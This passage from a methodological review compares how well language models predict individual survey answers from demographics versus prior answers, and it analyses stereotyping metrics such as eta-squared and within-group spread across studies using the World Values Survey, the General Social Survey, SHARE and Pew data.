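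The prior answers probably contained useful information that GPT-4o didn't use. The vote among similar respondents in the previous section matched people on their value statements and reached 59.47% on the refined statements, though it also used those people's answers to the target question. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 37.97% on the refined statements with the same 200 statements. This was higher than GPT-4o's score, although Llama was nine points behind on the polar statements. GPT-4o's result looks more like a weakness in how it handled degrees of opinion than a limit on what a model can learn from prior answers.

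### Religion, politics and sport

How well demographics predict compared with prior answers also depends on the subject. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used a debate website instead of a survey, which allowed tests on subjects that pollsters rarely ask about. Users of Debate.org voted for the side they agreed with in a debate, and the team turned each vote into a sentence such as "I disagree with the following: Climate change is a hoax." The data cover 5,775 users between 2007 and 2018. Each user's profile contained the oldest 80% of their beliefs, about 16 on average, and the team used the newest 20% for testing. They removed any profile belief with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a test belief.

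Nine open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted "agree" or "disagree". The team scored them with macro F1, which requires a model to do well on both answers. For each answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is how often the model is right when it predicts that answer, and recall is the share of the people who gave it that the model identifies. Macro F1 is the average over the two answers. If users split evenly, a model that always predicts "agree" has an accuracy of 50% but a macro F1 of only 33%.

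The table gives the mean over the nine models, in percent.

| Topic | Test beliefs | Nothing | Demographics | Prior beliefs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4,540 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 5,815 | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Science | 1,771 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Entertainment | 1,172 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Sports | 654 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
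| All topics | 26,852 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

Over all topics, demographics improved predictions by 5.5 points, prior beliefs by only slightly more (6.0), and the two together by 7.3. The gains therefore overlap by 4.2 points, so most of what either input contributed was also in the other. This is probably because the demographic input included the user's political and religious ideology, which is close to stating their views on subjects such as taxes and God.

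Malone and colleagues conclude that demographics matter more for beliefs tied to identity, such as politics and religion, while prior beliefs matter more for taste. Their results support the claim about taste fairly well. In sports, demographics added two points and prior beliefs almost six, and in entertainment demographics made the predictions slightly worse. The evidence for the claim about identity is weaker. Demographics led by less than a point in both politics and religion, and when the team had the nine models vote on each prediction, prior beliefs scored higher than demographics on both religion (69.6 to 67.8) and politics (61.4 to 60.7). It is safer to say that demographics help a lot with politics and religion and very little with sports. Some categories, such as fashion with 50 test beliefs, are too small to support any ranking.

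The older experiments show a similar pattern. In Hwang and colleagues' test, GPT-3's accuracy on political views rose from 41% with no information about the respondent to 51% with demographics and ideology, and only to 52% with eight opinions added. On guns, the same steps raised it from 40% to 51% to 63%. On gender and leadership, demographics lowered accuracy from 50% to 45%, and adding opinions raised it to 59%. Adding opinions lowered accuracy only on automation, from 49% to 48%, a drop too small to mean much with 100 people.

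On the polar statements of the World Values Survey, a profile of 200 value statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religion from 37.2% to 72.8%, and on migration from 32.4% to 52.7%. Accuracy on economic values, happiness, science and political systems changed by about a percentage point or less. Happiness had little room for improvement, since GPT-4o was already right 79.7% of the time without a profile, but economic values started at only 58.3%. People's religious answers are consistent with each other and with much of the rest of the questionnaire, whereas their answers on competition or income differences may be related to few of the survey's other questions.

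### Simulated savers in Europe

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared the two inputs on questions about retirement, money and health. They used data on respondents in France, Germany and Spain from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people over 50. One set of simulated respondents, or agents, was given seven facts about each person: country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. The other set was given those facts and about 175 of the same person's survey answers, so the study can't show how well the answers would predict on their own.

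The survey's data agreement ruled out models that run on a company's servers, so the team ran Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They also trained a random forest on other respondents' answers to each target question. The F1 scores in the table are averages over the options, weighted by how common each option is.

| Question | Measure | Demographics | Survey answers | Random forest |
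|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good is your health? | F1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| How often do you need help with medical instructions? | F1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Can your household make ends meet? | F1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| How much financial risk would you take? | F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Has your memory changed since the last interview? | F1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| How likely are you to work full-time after 63? | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

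The longer profile gave better individual predictions on 14 of the 15 questions and tied on the one about changes in memory. It also beat the random forest on four questions, although the forest was trained on answers from thousands of other people, or hundreds for some questions.

The predicted shares were also closer to the real shares with survey answers than with demographics. Garzón and colleagues measured the gap with the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, where pₖ and qₖ are the real and predicted shares of option k. This distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Its average over the 15 questions fell from 0.42 with demographics to 0.28 with survey answers. On self-rated health, it fell from 0.51 to 0.13.

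The difference arose partly because the demographic agents' answers clustered near the middle of each scale. Asked how likely they are to work full-time after 63, real respondents mostly say either very likely or very unlikely. The survey agents also formed two groups, while the demographic agents gave answers closer to the centre. On a question about compound interest, the demographic agents gave the correct answer of €2,420 almost every time, more often than real respondents did. The survey agents made a few more of the usual mistakes, but still fewer than real respondents, and they never answered "don't know" to the question about financial risk.

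Neither input was clearly better in a further test, in which the team built agents from the 2004 General Social Survey and tried to reproduce a study of 270 working Americans. The study had found that people save more for retirement if they know about financial planning, think about the future and tolerate risk, and that these effects depend on one another. The demographic agents came closer on the separate effects. Their coefficients for knowledge, future outlook and risk were 0.60, 0.19 and 0.16, compared with 0.51, 0.25 and 0.16 among people and 0.83, 0.09 and 0.05 among the survey agents. Only the survey agents produced a significant interaction among all three traits, which the team counts in these agents' favour. But their interaction between risk and future outlook had the opposite sign to the one among people, and they produced another interaction that the original study hadn't found.

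### Survey answers and interviews with a 2026 model

In their experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues compared five inputs: demographics, survey answers, a short paragraph in which participants described themselves, the transcript of a two-hour interview, and the interview combined with the survey answers. An AI voice interviewer followed an existing script and added its own follow-up questions. The team withheld each target answer and dropped General Social Survey questions that overlapped substantially with other questions or with the interview script.

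| What Opus 5.5 received | General Social Survey accuracy | Correlation on personality | Average error in money games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

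On the General Social Survey, prior answers beat demographics by almost nine points, a much larger margin than in the experiments with GPT-4o or the small open models. Demographics closed only about 5% of the gap between the most-common-answer baseline and people's own consistency, while survey answers closed half. The self-descriptions did no better than demographics, probably because a paragraph about somebody's background and personality contains few opinions.

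Survey answers also made accuracy more even across political groups. The gap in Opus 5.5's accuracy between the ideological groups it predicted best and worst was 7.9 points with demographics and 4.5 points with survey answers.

Prior answers didn't have this advantage in the games, where participants made choices with real money at stake, such as how much to share with a stranger. Error here is the distance between the real and predicted choices on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the five inputs did reliably better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which has an error of 0.28. Agents built from demographics tracked individual differences better, with a correlation of 0.56 with people's choices, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for agents built from surveys and interviews. The team attributes the poor results to the agents choosing the most profitable option more often than people do,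 whatever information they are given about the person. The advantage of prior answers in predicting other survey answers therefore may not extend to predicting behavior.

### How many answers, and how close to the question

The number of prior answers explains less of the disagreement between these studies than one might expect. For GPT-4o on the polar statements, the first 50 value statements added 5.8 points and the next 150 added 2.9. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The debate-site models' performance mostly declined once the profile had more than 50 beliefs. In the Pew test, just eight opinions added nine points.

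Those eight opinions were about the same topic as the target question, and the team chose them for their similar wording. In one sample prompt, the target question is how important it is for gun owners to take safety courses, and seven of the person's eight earlier answers are about guns and one is about health. The 50 value statements, by contrast, were a random selection from 13 topics. A few answers closely related to the target question can evidently be as useful for prediction as many less related ones.

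Answers about one topic sometimes help a model predict answers about another. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with answers from one topic at a time. Nine answers about religion raised its accuracy on ethical questions, such as whether particular acts are justifiable, from 65.5% to 74.1%. All 200 statements, including other ethical answers, raised it only to 77.8%. Twenty answers about ethics raised accuracy on religion from 37.2% to 64.3%. But six answers about corruption lowered accuracy on migration from 32.4% to 24.0%, so answers from an unsuitable topic can make predictions worse than using no prior answers.

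Some of the gains are also less impressive because the prior questions are so close to the target question. Hwang and colleagues don't describe removing questions from the same battery. Garzón and colleagues withheld only the target question, leaving others from the same section in the profile. They acknowledge that this may have raised the scores, but point out that the random forest had the same information. The debate-site study filtered related questions more strictly and found by far the smallest advantage for prior beliefs, which is consistent with near-duplicates accounting for part of the advantage in the other studies.

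Directly stated answers can't easily account for all of the gain over demographics, because the interviews helped as much as the survey answers did. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and give some basis for inferring, more or less directly, the answers to about four in ten. Suppose Opus 5.5 got every stated answer right, and would have got the usual 60% of them right with demographics. The other 40% of that tenth of the questions would add about four points, while the interviews added nine. At least half the gain would then have come from inference, as when a model works out that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

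A respondent's answer to a similar question can also mislead the model. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a Black Protestant Democrat had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" didn't describe them well. The target question asked how well being a supporter of Black Lives Matter described them. With only demographics and ideology, GPT-3 correctly predicted that the description would fit. Given the earlier answer as well, it predicted "does not describe me well", apparently because the two questions shared wording and answer options. Hwang and colleagues describe this as one of the most common errors.

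### Does a stronger model make more of prior answers?

Demographics are easier to use than prior answers, because a model only has to recall what people of a certain kind tend to think. With prior answers, it has to work out what a particular combination of opinions implies, so they should help stronger models more. Most of the evidence supports this. Among the nine debate-site models, the three with the best overall scores, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, each did 1.3 to 2.0 points better with prior beliefs than with demographics, while three of the other six did worse. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, improved significantly when Jiang and colleagues added demographics to its value statements, while GPT-4o barely changed. In Park and colleagues' experiment, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters reached 69.0% with surveys and interviews, almost four points behind Opus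 5.5 with the same material.

Model strength can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024 and still did better with demographics on the refined statements. Results also depend on what a study counts as demographic, and demographics may predict nearly as well as prior answers because they include ideology. In the debate-site data they include political and religious ideology, and in the World Values Survey they include religion and social class. In Sorensen and colleagues' Pew test, where they included party and ideology, 32 prior answers predicted better by little more than a point. The seven facts in the SHARE study include no such information, and there the longer profile predicted much better.

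Among these comparisons, only the one by Park and colleagues uses a frontier model from 2026, and its five agents omit two of the four input conditions: no information about the respondent, and demographics combined with only survey answers. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only demographics, and Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl gave Gemini 3.7 Flash only prior answers. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a current frontier model under all four conditions with the same people and questions. Doing so with the refined World Values Survey statements would require no new interviews and would show whether the reversal in GPT-4o's results was a flaw of one 2024 model or a lasting difficulty with judging how strongly people hold their views.

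## How predictions fall back on group stereotypes

A model that receives only Halina's sex, age, country and education has to predict her answers from what it has learned about older Polish women. The prediction may be wrong about her but describe her group fairly, or it may misdescribe the group, for example by making older Polish women seem more alike than they are. Individual accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers need other measures to detect stereotyping.

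### Three errors and one index

Predictions can pull everybody towards the overall average, which makes groups look more similar than they are. The demographic agents in the SHARE study showed some of this, with answers that clustered near the middle of the scale. Predictions can also vary too little within a group, so that every older Polish woman gives nearly the same answer. Or they can exaggerate the differences between groups, so that older and younger Poles seem to disagree about everything. One model can make more than one of these errors. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested simulated versions of real individuals, lists too little variation in answers and demographic stereotyping as separate distortions.

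Chen and colleagues measure stereotyping with eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance).

Between-group variance measures how far the group averages are from the overall average, and within-group variance measures how far people are from their own group's average. If η² is 0, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and if it is 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer. The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the η² among real people, so a positive index means that group membership explains more of the variation in the model's answers than in real people's answers.

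Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a ten-point scale. Their averages are 4 and 6, and the variance within each group is 4. Each average is one point from the overall average of 5, so the between-group variance is 1² = 1 and η² is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. A model predicts averages of 3.5 and 6.5, with a variance of 0.5 within each group. Its between-group variance is 1.5² = 2.25 and its η² is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.5) = 0.82, so its stereotyping index is 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62.

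That model makes two errors at once. The table separates them and adds some other cases.

| Answers | Group averages | Variance within groups | η² | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4 and 6 | 4 | 0.20 | – |
| Exaggerated gap only | 3.5 and 6.5 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Too little variety only | 4 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Exaggerated gap and too little variety | 3.5 and 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
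| Groups pulled together only | 4.5 and 5.5 | 4 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| All differences halved | 4.5 and 5.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

In this example, most of the index comes from the lack of variety rather than the exaggerated gap. A high index therefore doesn't show that a model's average for each group is wrong. An index of zero doesn't prove accuracy either, since the model in the last row halves every difference between people and still scores 0. Researchers should report the group averages and the variance within groups alongside the index.

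### Four models that saw only demographics

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. For the General Social Survey questions, the prompt included the respondent's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. For the World Values Survey questions, it included age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The models answered for about 100 respondents per question, while the real η² came from everyone with the necessary data: 14,704 Americans and 91,774 people in 63 countries.

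Each model gave a single answer in one version of the test and a probability for every option in the other. The accuracies below are from the single-answer version. The median index is the middle value across all combinations of question and demographic attribute that the team could score.

| Survey | Model | Individual accuracy | Demographic lookup | Median index, single answers | Median index, probabilities |
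|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.9% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| General Social Survey | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| General Social Survey | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 58.9% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| General Social Survey | Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 58.9% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| World Values Survey | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| World Values Survey | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 38.8% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
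| World Values Survey | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 38.8% | 0.03 | Mostly unusable |
| World Values Survey | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 38.8% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

No model beat the lookup on either survey. On the World Values Survey, where most questions have ten-point scales, the models were 14 to 22 points behind. Giving credit for near misses didn't change the ranking. On those questions, the models' single answers were off by an average of 1.83 to 2.05 scale points, compared with 1.74 for the lookup.

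The median index was positive for every model on both surveys. For Sonnet's single answers, the index was reliably above zero in 10 of 12 combinations on the American survey and 31 of 32 on the other. The most striking case was confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers but up to about 67% in a model's. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real answers on whether it is better for men to achieve outside the home while women look after the family, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

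These are extreme cases, and the medians are much lower, at 0.14 or below. The probabilities also suggest that the typical distortion is smaller than the bank example implies. Sonnet's average log-loss was 0.84 on the American survey, compared with 0.81 for the lookup, and 1.88 on the World Values Survey, compared with 1.85. A model that was confidently wrong about most groups would have had a much higher log-loss.

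Larger models didn't stereotype less by this measure. Sonnet had a higher index than Haiku throughout, and the larger Llama had a higher index than the smaller one for single answers. But the smaller Llama's low index isn't necessarily a strength, because random answers also lower the index. A model that answered completely at random would have an index below zero wherever real groups differ, because group membership would explain almost nothing about its answers.

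Chen and colleagues also estimated how stereotyping might mislead somebody who uses simulated respondents to choose an audience, by comparing the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale. With Sonnet's single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The model predicted the wrong group as highest in 50% of combinations on the American survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. On whether people should take more responsibility for themselves or leave it to the government, the gap between education groups was less than 5 points in the real answers and 74 points in the model's.

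### What the lookup itself would score

The stereotyping index compares predictions with real answers, but even the best possible predictions vary less than real answers do, which limits how much these results prove. A program given only demographics makes the same best guess for everyone in a demographic cell, so its predictions don't vary within that cell, even if it models every group perfectly.

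The size of this effect follows from the definition of η². Suppose a program gives each person the average answer of real people with the same demographics. Let R² be the share of the real variation that all the demographics together explain, and let η² be the share that one of them explains, such as political views. The program's group averages are correct, so its between-group variance matches the real one. But its total variance is only R² times the real total. In its predictions, political views therefore explain

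η² / R².

In the example with averages of 4 and 6, group membership is the only information, so R² and η² are both 0.20. The program predicts 4 for everyone in one group and 6 for everyone in the other. The η² of its predictions is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, and its stereotyping index is 0.80. This is worse than the index of 0.62 for the model that exaggerated the gap, even though the program gets both averages exactly right.

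The same formula gives a rough test of Chen and colleagues' two extreme cases. For an ideal guesser to reach 67% on confidence in banks, all seven attributes in the prompt together would have to explain 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.2% of the real variation. Age, race, education and the rest would then add almost nothing to what political views explain, so the model probably did exaggerate. On gender roles, an ideal guesser would reach 60% to 69% if the seven attributes explained 14% to 17% of the variation. This is quite plausible for a question on which political views alone explain 10%, so that result may not show stereotyping.

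The formula applies to predicted averages, but the lookup predicts the most common answer, so its η² is harder to predict. If "only some" confidence in banks is the most common answer in every cell, the lookup gives everybody the same prediction and η² is undefined, because there is no variation to explain. If the most common answer depends only on political category and differs between categories, η² is 1. Chen and colleagues don't report an index for the lookup or for their regression, although they had the predictions needed to calculate it. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of a model's index is avoidable.

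The models' single answers behaved like fixed guesses. When the team ran the same American prompts twice, only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's changed. Fixed guesses can inflate the gaps between groups. If 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement, the best single guess is "disagree" for everyone in the first group and "agree" for everyone in the second, so a gap of 10 points becomes a gap of 100. This could account for part of the inflation in Sonnet's answers. It explains the 74-point gap between education groups less convincingly, because best guesses would also vary a lot between countries, which would blur the differences by education.

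Probabilities avoid the problem if the analysis uses all of them. A model that assigned 45% and 55% correctly would reproduce the real gap and the real variety, and its index would be zero. When Sonnet gave probabilities, its median index was still about 0.10 on both surveys. From their description, Chen and colleagues seem to have used the full spread of each set of probabilities, but they don't give the calculation. If they did use it, Sonnet's result is their best evidence of real stereotyping.

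The team used Cramér's V to check that the index didn't depend on how they numbered the answers. Cramér's V was also higher for the models than for real people, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it would be high for any set of fixed guesses.

### Life satisfaction in 66 countries

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) measured the spread within groups directly, using 93,901 respondents from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Six models predicted each person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, from a profile that combined demographics with answers about trust, religion, hardship and control over one's life. These profiles were much richer than Chen and colleagues'. Powdthavee left out the question about happiness because it is so similar to the one about satisfaction.

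He sorted people into ten groups by household income and calculated the standard deviation of life satisfaction in each. The table gives the average of these standard deviations and how much predicted or real satisfaction rises with each step up the income scale.

| Source | Spread within income groups | Rise per income step |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 2.17 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.256 |
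| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.262 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.284 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.240 |

The models exaggerated the difference between rich and poor only a little, if at all. Their slopes were 10% to 31% steeper than the real one, but five of the six fall within the real slope's 95% interval of 0.176 to 0.263. The models underestimated the variation within income groups by much more. For Claude Sonnet 5, the steeper slope multiplies the ratio of between-group to within-group variance by about 1.5, while the smaller spread within groups multiplies it by about 5.8. A stereotyping index would combine both effects into one large number, which might mislead a reader into thinking Claude had greatly overestimated how much happier rich people are.

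Some of the lost variety is ordinary shrinkage. If a profile explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers, the best possible predictions have a standard deviation of √R² times the real one. With an R² of 0.25, they would have half the real spread. The remaining variation comes from things the profile doesn't contain, so the narrower spread isn't a flaw in the predictor. Powdthavee makes a similar point and shows that two conventional regressions, trained on real life-satisfaction data, also compressed the spread.

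The formula also gives the share of variation within income groups that the profile would have to explain for each model's spread to be right. GPT-5.6 Luna's spread is 40% of the real one, so the profile would have to explain 0.40² = 16%. Gemini's is 76% of the real one, so the profile would have to explain 57%, and predicting life satisfaction that well would be surprising. So although Gemini comes closest to the real spread, its guesses may well vary too much, and GPT's may be closer to what the evidence supports. Some of Gemini's extra spread could also be random, because Powdthavee collected one prediction per person and left each company's default settings in place.

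He doesn't report the regressions' raw spread, which would have shown roughly how much shrinkage to expect. Another way to separate shrinkage from error is to fit a line that predicts people's real answers from the model's predictions. For ideal guesses, the line has a slope of 1, because people whose predictions differ by two points also differ by two points on average in reality. A slope below 1 means the model exaggerates differences between people, and a slope above 1 means it understates them. A researcher can fit the line within each group and again to the group averages to see whether the model exaggerates differences between individuals, between groups, or both.

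Powdthavee mainly wanted to know whether the models preserve differences in variety between groups. Life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most richer ones. He divided each income group's standard deviation by the average across all ten groups, separately for the real respondents and each model. Among real respondents, the poorest group was 45% above the average and the seventh group 15% below it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 58% above and 17% below. All six models reproduced the general decline in variety as income rises, though none matched the real pattern exactly. They also correctly predicted more variety among unemployed people than among employed ones, and among people with less education. So the models didn't treat poor people as a uniform group, even though they made everybody too similar.

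Powdthavee also tested how much Claude relied on the income label itself by giving each of 2,000 profiles all ten income positions in turn and leaving everything else unchanged. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per step, more than half of the 0.262 in the main test. Swapping the label helps detect stereotypes because nothing else differs between predictions for the same person. A change isn't automatically a mistake, since income may predict satisfaction even among people who give the same answers to the other questions. Powdthavee doesn't report the income slope from a regression on real answers that includes the rest of the profile, which is the right comparison for the 0.154.

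The normalised spread of Claude's predictions fell by 0.055 per income step when the profiles included income and by 0.054 when they didn't. The pattern evidently came from other details in the profiles, such as hardship, work and a sense of control, rather than from a belief about how much poor people differ from one another.

### Value answers can trigger stereotypes too

Replacing Halina's demographics with her opinions doesn't remove the risk, because people also have stereotypes about what religious or conservative people think. Wu and Xiao (November 2026) give a clear example in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for every option.

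A Pew survey of September 2017 asked whether men and women are basically similar or basically different in what they are good at in the workplace. Wu and Xiao told Jev a respondent's sex and whether the respondent had said that "have traditional values" described them well. They asked for the probability that a random respondent with those answers would choose "similar", then compared it with the weighted share among 1,242 real respondents. They did the same for a question about men's and women's approach to parenting.

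| Respondents | Workplace: real share "similar" | Workplace: Jev | Parenting: real share "similar" | Parenting: Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with traditional values | 56.3% | 16.0% | 31.4% | 12.3% |
| Other men | 78.0% | 80.7% | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Women with traditional values | 62.4% | 19.7% | 29.7% | 15.0% |
| Other women | 72.7% | 84.7% | 38.1% | 77.0% |

Men who described themselves as traditional were less likely than other men to consider the sexes similar at work, as Jev predicted, but the real gap was 22 points and Jev predicted 65. Among women, Jev again predicted a gap of 65 points, but the real gap was 10, small enough to be due to chance. Most traditional men and women said "similar", so a program that turned Jev's probabilities into single answers would have been wrong about most of them.

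Ordinary shrinkage can't explain this result, because Jev returned probabilities and an ideal model would have returned 56% for the traditional men. The result is therefore better evidence of a stereotype than a high η² among single answers would be.

Adding the person's answer about traditional values to a prompt that gave only their sex also made predictions worse on the workplace question, raising the average Brier score by 0.25 (lower is better). It made no clear difference on the parenting question. Even when Jev was told that the answers dated from 2017, adding the answer about values still raised the score by 0.24.

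Jev exaggerates some connections between answers and understates others. Wu and Xiao compared real and predicted odds ratios, which measure how strongly two answers go together and equal 1 when there is no connection. Among the ten pairs in which Jev used a recorded answer to predict another, it made the connection too strong in four, too weak in three and about right in three. People who think the economic system is unfair are more likely to say that corporations make too much profit, with a real odds ratio of 6.7 and a predicted one of 9.9. People who expect race relations to improve by 2050 are also more likely to expect better public education, with a real odds ratio of 7.5 and a predicted one of 2.6. For views of the economy and of labour unions, the real odds ratio was 2.8 and the predicted one was 2.7.

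Wu and Xiao chose these questions by hand and tested one version of one model, so the counts don't show how common exaggeration is. Both questions about men and women were among the four exaggerated pairs, perhaps because "traditional values" is strongly associated with gender roles in ordinary writing. Many respondents may have had family or religion in mind instead. A profile with several concrete answers would probably reduce the error. For example, if a man's profile included his disagreement that men make better political leaders, a view Halina shares, the model could use that answer instead of relying on the label.

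### When accuracy differs between groups

A model can also describe some groups better than others. Jiang and colleagues measured this with the Value Inequity Index. For each demographic attribute, they calculated the model's accuracy in every group and took the standard deviation of those accuracies. The index is the average over all the attributes:

Value Inequity Index = (1 / K) Σₖ σₖ,

where K is the number of attributes and σₖ is the standard deviation between the groups of attribute k, in percentage points. If a model is right about 60% of men's answers and 66% of women's, the standard deviation for sex is 3. If it is right equally often for every group, the index is 0. The paper's text mentions 13 attributes, but its published averages cover 16.

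The ten models in the test received people's value statements and no demographics. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an index of 3.03, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.14 and Llama-3.1-70B 1.94. An earlier version of GPT-4o had an index of 2.87 but the same overall accuracy as Llama, 63.7%, so models with equal average accuracy can differ in how evenly that accuracy is distributed. These models are now old, and the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

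GPT-4o's accuracy varied most between continents (a standard deviation of 5.67 points) and between people born in different countries (5.10). It varied less with immigration status (4.62) and education (4.06), and hardly at all between men and women (0.50). A model's accuracy can evidently depend on where people live even when the prompt doesn't name the place, perhaps because its training text contains more from some countries than others.

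Some groups are also easier to predict, whatever the method. Llama-3.1-8B did best on respondents from Oceania, all of whom were New Zealanders. Jiang and colleagues found that the New Zealanders' answers clustered on fewer options than those from other continents, which makes them easier to guess. A fair comparison would require calculating the same index for the most-common-answer baseline, and only inequality beyond that level would point to a problem with the model. Small groups also raise the index because their accuracies vary by chance.

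The Value Inequity Index doesn't measure stereotyping. A model that gave every person the standard answer for their group could be similarly accurate across groups, and so have a low index. It would still be wrong about everyone who disagrees with their group. Random guessing would also produce a low index.

### Scoring people who disagree with their group

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on stereotypes is to score its predictions for people who don't fit them. Halina is one such person if most older Polish women with a secondary education would agree that employers should put citizens first when jobs are scarce, since she disagreed.

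There is some evidence that language models are worse at simulating people whose views are unusual for their group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) tested how well models write from a persona's viewpoint, and found them on average 9.7% less steerable towards personas with such views than towards those with typical views. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a similar failure with personas who support military spending but are socially liberal. The model often drops one of these views and produces an ideologically consistent persona. The paper suggests that its own training method may penalise contradictions too heavily, and that the training data contain mostly people with consistent ideologies. Both papers examine generated text rather than held-out survey answers, so researchers still have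 to test whether the problem also affects predicted survey answers.

The check needs no new data:

1. Choose the groups, such as people with the same country, age band and education. Find each group's most common answer to each held-out question, using respondents outside the test set.
2. Call a test respondent's answer typical if it matches the group's most common answer, and atypical if it doesn't.
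3. Report the model's accuracy on typical and atypical answers separately.

The invented example below has one group and one agree-or-disagree question. Of 1,000 people, 600 give the typical answer and 400 the atypical one.

| Method | Accuracy on typical answers | Accuracy on atypical answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Model that mostly repeats the group's answer | 95% | 7.5% | 60% |
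| Model that uses the person's own answers | 75% | 37.5% | 60% |

All three methods have an overall accuracy of 60%, but only the last one identifies a substantial share of the people who disagree with their group.

A model could raise its accuracy on atypical answers by predicting unusual answers at random, so this accuracy should be added to the accuracy on typical answers. If a model's predictions within a group are unrelated to what individuals think, the sum can't reliably exceed 100%, because predicting atypical answers more often lowers accuracy among typical people as much as it raises accuracy among the others. The sum is 100% for the lookup, and 102.5% and 112.5% for the two models. This limit applies within a single group and question, so researchers should calculate the sum for each combination and then average the results. Pooling everyone first can push the sum above 100% even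 for a model with no information about individuals.

A model that is right about typical people and wrong about atypical ones has an accurate picture of the group but applies it to everybody. Low accuracy on typical answers suggests that the picture itself is wrong. In Wu and Xiao's workplace question, for example, the typical answer among traditional men was "similar", but Jev's most probable answer was "different". Jev would have been wrong about the typical men and right about the atypical ones.

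The check is worth running with demographic conditioning, value conditioning and a combination of the two. Giving the model Halina's opinions should raise its accuracy on her atypical answers. If adding her demographics back to the prompt lowers accuracy again, the model is giving her group too much weight.

Mistakes are more common among atypical answers than among typical ones. Suppose 90% of a group hold one view, 10% hold the opposite view, and each person ticks the wrong box 5% of the time. Then 9.5% of the group give the atypical answer and mean it, while 4.5% give it by mistake, so about a third of the atypical answers are mistakes. People's overall retest consistency of around 80% is therefore too high a ceiling on prediction accuracy for atypical answers. Where a survey has asked the same people twice, a researcher can limit the check to those who gave the atypical answer both times.

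## Training models on respondents' answers

Most of the experiments so far changed only the prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into probabilities, so that real respondents' answers become more probable. (Parameters are often called weights, but they are unrelated to survey weights.) A model trained on a survey can learn from the data how people in general answer a question. Estimating this without such training was GPT-4o's main weakness on the World Values Survey.

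### One training example

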